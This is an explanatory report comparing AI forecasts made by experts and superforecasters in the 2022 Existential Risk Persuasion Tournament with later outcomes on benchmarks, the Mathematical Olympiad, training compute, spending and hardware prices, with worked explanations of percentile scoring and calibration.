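# How AI experts' 2022 forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared with what happened

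## What were the experts asked to forecast about AI, and how can the answers be scored?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The economist Ezra Karger runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. They estimated the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes as far out as 2100. They also answered dozens of questions about nearer and more ordinary outcomes, such as how AI systems would score on standard tests and how much those systems would cost to train.

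By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions on all subjects were known, including some of these nearer ones, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), a summary of its longer report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. FRI found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, although the two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects. The value of that comparison depends on who answered the AI questions and what form their answers took.

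### How the tournament worked

Participants first entered forecasts alone, before they could see anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts from all the subject areas, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of debate. In the last stage, the members of each team read other teams' forecasts and could update their own once more. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and the explanations ran to more than five million words. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), an economic study that relies on the tournament's forecasts, reports that the typical participant spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

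Everyone had to forecast the existential risks, but each participant received only a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions, including those about AI, with the option of answering more. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Karger said that as a result, too few people gave both an early and a late answer to the shorter-run questions for FRI to measure whether the groups converged. He called this a flaw of the project. FRI therefore reports final forecasts, which people gave after they had the chance to hear the other side.

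The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. Tetlock's research team had advertised it as a contest in both, in a recruitment form that called it the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. For accuracy, FRI held grant money in escrow to pay bonuses on the questions due in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. A standard example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7.

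A bonus paid after 2100 would not motivate participants, so for the long-run risks FRI also asked them to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded accurate predictions. It paid further bonuses to people who combined good predictions of this kind with persuasive explanations. Despite these incentives, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

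Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Most of the public first noticed language models after that release, but the participants already knew about them. In their write-ups, teams cited GPT-3, the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and rumours about GPT-4.

### Who counted as an expert

FRI invited people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks who had worked on one of the tournament's subjects, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI took more experts on AI than on climate change because the tournament had more questions about AI. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger acknowledged that the group was a convenience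 sample of people willing to spend four months forecasting.

Readers discussing FRI's 2023 post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted figures from the full tournament report on how the experts differed from the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% compared with 19%). Those who stayed may well have differed from AI researchers at large in how fast they expected AI to progress.

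FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its 2025 texts list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The 2025 figures are probably right, because a reader's comment under the earlier summary attributes what appears to be a superforecaster estimate to 88 people, which is too many for a group of 80. The discrepancy makes little difference to the AI comparison.

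A much more serious problem is that few of the experts on any AI question were AI specialists. FRI uses "domain expert" for someone forecasting within their own field, so a nuclear weapons specialist is a domain expert on questions about warheads but not on questions about AI benchmarks. According to a post by Hadshar and FRI on the tournament's AI timelines, five AI specialists forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and nine forecast the date of the first "advanced AI". Between 27 and 34 superforecasters answered the same questions. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* lists five to seven domain experts on the questions about spending and training efficiency, out of 14 to 19 experts of every kind. For those questions, FRI chose to publish the figures for the larger group, about two-thirds of whom worked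 on something other than AI.

The median forecast of such a small group can change a lot if one or two people are replaced. In the tournament, five AI specialists gave a median chance of 25% that world output would, in some year before 2100, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%, and that median is the middle person's answer. FRI asked the same question in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and the median of the 23 AI specialists who answered was 5%. The survey offered no payment for accuracy and involved no discussion, which may also account for part of the gap.

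### The AI questions

The questions ranged from narrow measurements to judgements about the arrival of human-level machines. Many had several dates attached, and FRI seems to count each date separately, which probably explains why it counts 172 questions and Clancy counts 59.

| Type | What participants forecast | When the answer is due |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The best score of any AI system on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Resolved by mid-2025 |
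| Mathematical Olympiad | The year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | No fixed date; resolved in July 2025 |
| Training compute | The amount of computation in the largest AI experiment | First date at the end of 2024 |
| Training spending | The money spent on compute in the largest AI experiment | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 |
| Hardware price | The lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 |
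| Training efficiency | The improvement since AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system of 2012, in the efficiency of training on the ImageNet picture collection | End of 2024 and 2030 |
| AI authorship | The year by which an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers | No fixed date |
| Advanced AI | The year in which one system would first pass four set tests | No fixed date |
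| AGI | The probability that Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Economic effects | US spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output from software and information services | 2030 |

The detailed rules of each question affect how to interpret a wrong forecast. For hardware, FRI asked about a chip's retail price at release, which excludes the discounts that large companies negotiate. For spending, the rules included models that their developers never released. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that participants did not mention unreleased models in their written arguments, and may have overlooked them or misunderstood the rules. If so, a spending forecast that was too low reflects a misreading of the question as well as a view about AI.

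The questions about powerful AI are harder to settle than the benchmark questions, whose answers are numbers that anyone can look up. To count as advanced AI, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a questioner tries to expose it as a machine. It must also answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The AGI question depends on the stated opinion of one philosopher.

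### From percentiles to a probability

For quantities such as a benchmark score, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecast. A forecaster's 75th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below. The 50th percentile is the median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. These five values roughly describe the forecaster's probability distribution, so they can be used to estimate how likely the forecaster thought the eventual result was.

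Take an invented case. An expert forecasts the best score on some benchmark and puts the 75th percentile at 85% and the 95th percentile at 95%. The best score turns out to be 90%, halfway between those two values. On a straight line between them, the result sits at percentile

75 + (90 − 85) / (95 − 85) × 20 = 85.

The expert therefore gave about an 85% chance to a lower score and about 15% to a score of 90% or higher.

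The straight line is an assumption made for convenience. The expert stated a 25% chance of a score above 85% and a 5% chance of one above 95%, so the probability of reaching 90% could be anywhere between 5% and 25%. The expert gave no percentile above the 95th, so any probability below 5% depends on a guess about the shape of the tail.

FRI reports its AI results as the probabilities that each group assigned to "the achieved outcomes" on the benchmarks. Its summary does not give the formula. The natural reading, as in the example, is the probability of a score at least as high as the one achieved, because the probability of any exact score is close to zero. For the Olympiad, an early date would be the surprise, so the relevant figure is the probability of a gold medal by 2025.

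In its 2023 posts, FRI combined a group's forecasts by taking the median across members for each percentile separately. The nine AI specialists' forecast for advanced AI was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. The ends of that range are the specialists' median answers for the 5th and 95th percentiles, so its width reflects how unsure individual forecasters were, not how far the nine disagreed with one another.

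Forecasts from a different contest can be read the same way. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began organising forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021 and later added his own. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for 2023, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. He had therefore given a 59% chance to a MATH score at least that high and a 34% chance to an MMLU score at least that high. His median forecast was a little too high for MATH and a little too low for MMLU, but neither result should have shocked him.

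### Underestimation and calibration

A forecaster has underestimated a quantity when the outcome is above their median, which should happen on about half of questions. Calibration is measured across many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 90% of outcomes should fall between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and only about 5% should fall above the 95th. Forecasters are badly calibrated when more than 10% of outcomes fall outside that range. If the expert in the invented case had a median of 75%, the result of 90% was 15 points above the median but still inside the expert's range. That expert underestimated progress, but one such result isn't evidence of bad calibration.

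The forecasts in Steinhardt's first round were both too low and badly calibrated. Forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the actual score was in the far right tail of their distributions. Wider ranges would have fixed the calibration but not the underestimation. They would also have made the forecasts less useful. A range from 0 to 100% is never wrong, so a good scoring rule rewards narrow ranges as well as truthful ones.

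With few questions, the two faults are hard to tell apart. FRI averaged the probability that each group gave to observed AI progress across four outcomes: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad. If the four were independent, all of them would exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's medians about one time in sixteen. They were not independent, because the same advance in language models raised several of the results, and a forecaster who did not foresee it in October 2022 would have been too low on most of them. If the four always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single test, and the chance of all of them exceeding the medians would be one in two.

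## How did the forecasts of benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad turn out?

AI systems beat the domain experts' median forecasts on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than the median expert expected. The superforecasters were further off on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

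| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These misses differ a lot in size. The experts thought the QuALITY result nearly as likely as not, so it hardly counts against them. They gave the Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance, or about one in twelve, so it was a real surprise. The superforecasters gave it about one chance in 43.

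The benchmark forecasts were almost certainly for 2024, most likely the end of the year. Jacob Steinhardt, the professor who ran the earlier forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU, examined the tournament's forecasts in 2023 and reported that FRI had asked only about 2024 and 2030. The first date in FRI's questions on training compute and spending was also the end of 2024. The June 2025 date sometimes given may come from the announcement of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, where FRI describes all 38 questions as having "resolved by mid-2025". The answers were known by then, but participants had made their forecasts for an earlier date.

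### What the benchmarks test

MATH consists of problems from US contests for the best high-school mathematicians. The problems are not multiple choice, so a system has to produce each answer itself. According to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right, and the computer science undergraduates who tried them for the test's creators scored between 40% and 90%. When the creators published MATH in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%. They found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models.

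MMLU draws its multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for graduate admission exams. Guessing at random gives about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020. Planned Obsolescence puts expert level, meaning the 95th percentile of human test-takers in each subject, at 89.8%. MMLU had less room to surprise forecasters than MATH did, because by 2022 scores were already well over halfway up the scale.

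QuALITY also uses multiple-choice questions, but they are about passages of several thousand words. The questions are designed so that readers cannot reliably answer them by skimming, so a system has to keep track of a long text and combine information from different parts of it.

### Minerva and the MATH forecasts

The record on MATH was still about 7% when the tournament began in June 2022. On June 30, Google reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a language model it had trained further on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text.

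Hardly anyone had expected this result. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had predicted 12.7% by that date. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above around 50% in 2026, four years later. The contest forecasters were somewhat unlucky with the timing. If Google had published a day later, Minerva would have missed the deadline for Steinhardt's June 2022 question, and their forecast would have looked much better.

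In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already achieved. The median date of the first-stage forecasts was around July, so many superforecasters probably entered theirs after Google's announcement without knowing about it. Steinhardt suggested that some may have run out of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they followed the field and heard about Minerva before the deadline. If so, their early lead came from hearing the news sooner, which is useful but different from anticipating a breakthrough.

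The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably by the final stage in October. At least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again. The domain experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. This was a bold forecast at the time, because it meant a gain of another 30 points in about two years, to above the roughly 75% that a Berkeley doctoral student had scored on the test.

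MMLU scores had also exceeded forecasts, reaching 68% in June 2022, when Steinhardt's forecasters expected 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4% in March 2023, less than five months after XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts. The best score cannot fall, so the 2024 result would be at least that high. One participant later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so the tournament's MMLU forecasts did not include their knowledge.

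### Steinhardt's check in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Steinhardt could not yet score the forecasts for 2024, so he compared them with newer ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Metaculus users had seen most of another year's news. He took the probability these users gave that the 2024 scores would exceed each XPT group's 95th percentile. If the XPT forecasts were well calibrated, such probabilities should average about 5% over many questions.

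On MATH, the Metaculus forecast gave about a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 25% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters'. On MMLU, the chances were 30% and 50%. Both groups therefore looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The experts had a narrower gap between their median and their 95th percentile but still did better, so their medians must have been higher.

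Steinhardt's own median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts', but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, and the Metaculus forecast gave only a 7% chance of a score above that. The experts' forecast was weaker than his at the upper end of its range. He attributed the difference mainly to his practice at calibration, since inexperienced forecasters tend to make their ranges too narrow.

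This method depends on the newer forecasts being accurate. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives its users' median forecast for June 2023 as 76.3%, with a 25th percentile of 70.7%. The result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The crowd therefore expected too much progress on MATH, and comparing the XPT forecasts with the crowd's may make them look slightly worse than they were. The crowd did better on the other benchmark. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* gives a median of 86.6%, and the result was 86.4%. But GPT-4's score was public by then, so this is weak evidence of the crowd's foresight.

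Overall, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about level in first place, followed by the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and the forecasters in his original contest. He also became somewhat more optimistic about expert forecasts. A year earlier, based on informal remarks in hallways, he had thought that machine learning researchers underestimated progress even more than generalist forecasters did. The XPT asked experts for written probabilities and offered money for accuracy, and he thought this extra effort probably helped.

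### Which scores count?

By the end of 2024, the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, had reached about that level in September. The forecasters in Steinhardt's first contest had expected about 50% by the middle of 2025.

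A score of 94.8% is hard to square with the 21.4% in FRI's results. The experts' 95th percentile was 95%, so their combined forecast gave only a little over 5% to a score of 94.8% or more. A straight line between their median and 95th percentile shows which score would match 21.4%, which corresponds to the 78.6th percentile:

80 + (78.6 − 50) / (95 − 50) × (95 − 80) ≈ 89.5.

One explanation is that FRI used a result of roughly 90%, perhaps because its rules excluded some higher scores. Another is that FRI averaged the probabilities of individual experts, a few of whom may have expected much higher scores than the median expert did. If the right score is 90%, the experts' forecast for MATH was moderately wrong. If it is 94.8% and the combined forecast is the right one to judge, MATH was at least as big a surprise as the Olympiad.

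People had already been arguing about which MATH scores to accept. In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The accepted record at the end of June, set without such tools, was 69.6%. A commenter who had helped collect MATH's human scores objected to counting the new result because the contests behind the benchmark ban calculators, and the people whose scores served as a comparison had worked without them. The commenter also argued that many of the answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a short program can try every possibility, and writing that program takes less mathematical skill than solving the problem. The commenter had no objection to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them. But a reader pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question about MATH did not rule out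 tools.

The best MATH score also depended on the rules about training data. The OpenAI team that reached 69.6% had a further method that added about ten points, but the team had trained it on data that Steinhardt's contest did not allow. So in the summer of 2023, someone could have reported a best score anywhere from about 70% to the mid-80s, a range as wide as the gap between the experts' median and their 95th percentile for 2024.

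Test questions can also leak into training data by accident. Developers train models on text from the internet, where copies of MATH problems and their solutions are easy to find, so a model may partly remember an answer that it appears to work out. The announcement of FrontierMath, a harder benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, attributed scores above 90% on tests such as MATH "partly" to this kind of contamination, in a passage that Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* reproduces. The forecasts were still wrong even if contamination raised the scores, because FRI asked about scores, and a good forecaster would have allowed for inflated ones. But in that case the experts were less wrong about what AI systems could do than about how they would score.

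### The Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. More than 100 countries send teams of up to six. Contestants write full solutions to six problems over two days, and each problem is worth seven points. The threshold for a gold medal varies from year to year, and in 2025 it was 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect solutions.

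Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that Google's AlphaProof had already set a high standard but that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Google and OpenAI then announced that experimental language models had solved the same five problems. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI said that three former medallists had graded its model's solutions and awarded 35 points. OpenAI arranged its own grading, which leaves some doubt, but the outcome does not depend on OpenAI alone because Google's model solved the same problems. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the organisers set new problems every year.

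FRI asked for the year of the first gold medal, and both groups' median forecasts were later than 2025. That year fell at about the 9th percentile for the domain experts, inside their range but near its early end, and at about the 2nd percentile for the superforecasters, outside their range.

The first gold came in 2025 partly by chance. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved before. If a second problem had been as hard as the sixth, both models might well have missed gold. Someone who had forecast the first gold for 2026 would therefore have understood the state of AI mathematics about as well as someone who had picked 2025. But the experts had given a more than 90% chance that the first gold would come after July 2025,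 and the unusually favorable set of problems only partly explains their error.

Like the forecasters three years earlier, traders on prediction markets had not expected the result, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up of reactions. Just before the announcements, some people cited the modest Olympiad performance of publicly available models as evidence of AI's limits.

### Bad luck or bias?

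If FRI's probabilities can be read as percentiles, all four outcomes fell between the domain experts' 5th and 95th percentiles. The MATH score was at about their 79th percentile, MMLU at the 75th and QuALITY just above the median. The three benchmark scores also fell within the superforecasters' 5th to 95th percentile range, although MATH and MMLU were above their 90th percentile.

Taken individually, only the Olympiad result was a serious surprise to the experts. But all four errors were in the same direction, which is more worrying. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the probability they give to progress at least as fast as what occurs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it should average 50% over many questions. The experts' average was 24.6%.

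Four questions can produce an average that low by chance. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of it happening to a calibrated forecaster would be

(0.214 + 0.25 + 0.435 + 0.086)⁴ / 24 ≈ 0.04,

or about one in 25. If the outcomes always rose and fell together, it would be about one in four. The four outcomes were linked, but not perfectly, so the real figure is probably somewhere between. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives about one in 1,000 with independent outcomes and one in ten with outcomes that move together.

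So the four results alone don't rule out bad luck, at least for the experts. But forecasters had already underestimated MATH and MMLU scores in 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. AI experts had again underestimated progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it by more.

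## How did the forecasts of training compute, spending and other AI indicators turn out?

XPT participants also forecast how much computation developers would use to train AI systems, what they would pay for it and how efficiently they would use it. Progress was again faster than the forecasts, which were furthest off on the growth of spending. The median forecast among all experts for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $60 million, which was probably too low, though not wildly. For 2030 they expected no more than about $180 million, and the leading companies have almost certainly passed that already.

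The evidence on these indicators is less direct than for the benchmarks. In its summary of the 2025 evaluation, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts "other AI progress indicators" among the resolved questions, but the only AI results it reports there are the three benchmark scores and the Olympiad gold. Most of the evidence on the other indicators comes from posts that Hadshar and FRI published in 2023. Hadshar and FRI compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates at the time, so they could identify forecasts that had already failed but could not give final results for 2024.

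### Training compute

The compute in a training run is roughly the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Hadshar's posts cover both quantities but give no median forecast for training compute.

Metaculus users have been forecasting the same total since January 2021, in the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The record was 31,700 petaFLOPS-days on one of the question's dates and 321,000, or about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, on a later one. The users' median forecast for the later date was about 17,000, too low by a factor of 19. That forecast was also below the earlier record, so they presumably made it before that record existed.

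This shows that another crowd badly underestimated the same quantity, but it doesn't test the XPT experts' own forecasts. At least one XPT team doubted that the trend in training compute would last. The team thought that perhaps the strongest reason to expect the trend to continue to 2030 was that a new technology, such as optical neural networks, could suddenly cut costs. Developers have since kept the trend going mainly by spending more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth will probably continue until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest did when that paper was written.

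### Spending on the largest run

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the median among all experts was $60 million. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* cites Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-4 cost $43 million in 2022 and that the largest run of 2023 cost about $61 million. The experts' forecast for the end of 2024 therefore roughly matched Epoch's estimate for 2023. If Epoch was right about GPT-4, the superforecasters' forecast was already too low when they made it, although OpenAI had not announced the model and outsiders did not know how much it was spending.

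The size of the miss also depends on how one counts the cost. Amortisation counts the share of the chips' purchase price that a training run uses up. Another method counts what a customer would pay to rent the same chips from a cloud provider. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI, thought that big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, according to Hadshar. By that estimate, if the $61 million is what the run cost its developer, an ordinary customer would have paid about $120 million to $180 million.

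The 2024 result can be roughly estimated from Epoch's assumption that spending on the largest training run would grow by 34% to 91.4% a year, though this estimate is not part of FRI's scoring. Starting from $61 million in 2023, spending would reach $82 million to $117 million in 2024. The median forecast of all experts would then be too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and the superforecasters' median by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3. If compute is valued at rental prices, the experts' error could be as large as a factor of six. All these figures cover only compute for the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments.

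The forecast growth rate was the bigger problem. All experts' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would rise by between 5.7% and 19.5% a year, a range entirely below Epoch's. Differences in annual growth compound over six years. At 19.5% a year, the top of the experts' range, $60 million in 2024 becomes 60 × 1.195⁶ ≈ $175 million in 2030.

| Annual growth from $60 million in 2024 | Source of the rate | Largest run in 2030 |
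|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Low end of all experts' range | $84 million |
| 19.5% | High end of all experts' range | $175 million |
| 34% | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $350 million |
| 91.4% | High end of Epoch AI's range | $2.9 billion |

The experts' rates are averages over 26 years, but the experts did not expect a burst of growth before 2030. Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence in 2023, reported that both groups expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Even the upper figure means growth of about 20% a year from the experts' 2024 median. Epoch's range was reasonable by comparison, because Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch, had estimated that the cost of final training runs roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022.

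Developers seldom publish what a single training run costs, so the best check on the largest runs of 2025 and 2026 is how much whole companies spend. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total covers much more than one training run, including serving customers, but the $180 million forecast for 2030 is less than 2% of it. A company with that budget very probably spends more than $180 million training its best model. If so, spending passed the 2030 forecast at least four years early.

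Cotra had forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. She became slightly less confident in August 2022, after technology shares fell, but by 2023 she again thought it likely. Whether or not any single run cost that much by 2025, her forecast allowed for much faster growth in spending than the XPT medians did.

### The price of computing

FRI converted the superforecasters' forecasts of hardware prices into the amount of computation a dollar would buy. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ and 1.5 × 10¹⁸. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of what a dollar bought was already above the 95th percentile, so the forecast had proved too low more than a year before its target date.

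Cotra's forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, more than five times the superforecasters' figure. Much of that gap comes from the wording of the XPT question, which excluded the bulk discounts she allowed for. It is less clear how much the wording contributed to the gap between the forecasts and Epoch's estimate. Hadshar reports that all experts' forecasts on hardware, spending and efficiency tended to be closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, so the experts were probably less wrong on price.

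At least part of the error came from outdated data. In team write-ups that Hadshar quotes, one team complained that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that FRI had cited in the question, so they forecast prices for 2024 that were worse than ones manufacturers had already achieved. The team thought this fully explained why its members' forecasts for 2024 were so far apart. Looking up the price of a recent chip would have prevented the mistake.

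### Training efficiency

For the efficiency question, participants forecast how much less compute developers would need by the end of 2024 and 2030 to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* had reported that developers could do this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet's creators had needed, and that the compute required had halved every 16 months. One team calculated that if this trend continued, the compute required would fall by a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030.

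All experts' forecasts implied that efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year from 2024 to 2030, according to Hadshar. The old trend of halving the compute every 16 months is equivalent to a factor of 1.68 a year, which is near the top of the experts' range. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Epoch researchers estimated that algorithms for computer vision had been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

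This suggests that the experts were again too pessimistic, but it isn't conclusive, because Epoch measured progress in vision models before the forecast period and did not measure the compute needed to match AlexNet in 2024. There may never be a satisfactory answer. Participants pointed out that the table FRI used as its reference was rarely updated, and one team found no sign that anyone had submitted new results to it. If nobody adds an entry, the official factor stays at 44 however much researchers improve their methods. Some of the lowest forecasts took this possibility into account, so they reflect expectations about record-keeping as well as about AI progress.

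### Why participants expected so little growth in spending

The teams' written arguments help explain the low spending forecasts. Several teams thought that costs had levelled off. One wrote that training costs had "been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and noted that the game-playing system AlphaZero and Google's language model PaLM had cost about the same. This was a reasonable conclusion from public information, but GPT-4, which had not yet been announced, had probably already cost more by August 2022.

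A second argument was that developers were running out of text. In 2022, DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that many language models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. One team concluded that developers would build smaller models and use less compute, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. That conclusion does not follow from DeepMind's result alone, because the result was about how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text. A developer that found more data could still spend a bigger budget on both. One participant doubted that the shortage would last, because other kinds of data, such as video, could still grow. The later growth in compute shows that limited data did not hold total spending down as the team expected.

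Teams also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google and wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Anthropic's spending alone shows that this was a very poor guide to the industry. One forecaster suggested that recent spending had been researchers showing off and that companies might soon come to their senses. Another team argued instead that rich companies were competing hard to develop and sell AI, which turned out to be a much better guide.

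Developers spent more on compute even though its price fell faster than the superforecasters expected. Some teams had thought that lower prices and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. But lower prices can also lead companies to buy more, because a developer has a reason to spend more if each dollar of compute produces a more valuable model.

One argument for low forecasts was partly right. A 2018 OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. One team observed that at this rate a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could afford. No such experiment took place. But it was a mistake to infer that compute would hardly grow, because companies could still afford a slower exponential trend. Later analysis, with more data, put the doubling time at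 about six months.

Discussion seems to have made the experts' spending forecasts worse. A reader who had consulted the full tournament report commented on the Planned Obsolescence post that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The reader thought the experts' forecasts were too low even at the start. Another reader suspected that superforecasters defer to one another too much.

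Few people answered these questions both early and late, so some of the movement may reflect a change in who was answering. But if the experts did change their minds, they moved away from the more accurate forecast, perhaps because the superforecasters' caution had worked well on slower-moving subjects.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

The errors about spending also affect forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In 2023, Epoch released a model that estimates this date from the compute required and from growth in spending, hardware and efficiency. With Epoch's inputs, the median date for transformative AI was 2036. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that the median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts of spending and efficiency, and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending made the largest difference. If the model is right, correcting the experts'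 2022 forecasts would now give an earlier date than 2052.

The experts probably didn't accept Epoch's model. With their inputs, it gave a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer in the survey after the tournament was 16%. The survey defined transformative AI by a jump in world output, and the model uses a different definition, which may explain some of the gap. The experts' answers were also inconsistent, because they gave a 10% chance to the same jump by 2100, a period that includes the years to 2070. Some respondents must have contradicted themselves, which is a reason not to read too much into small differences between long-range forecasts.

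The tournament also tested views about powerful AI more directly by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the median AI specialist gave a 9% chance that he would do so by 2030, compared with 3% for all experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The 9% comes from only five people. The specialists' median for 2050 was 46%. AI has progressed faster than they expected, which makes a positive answer by 2030 more likely than it looked in 2022.

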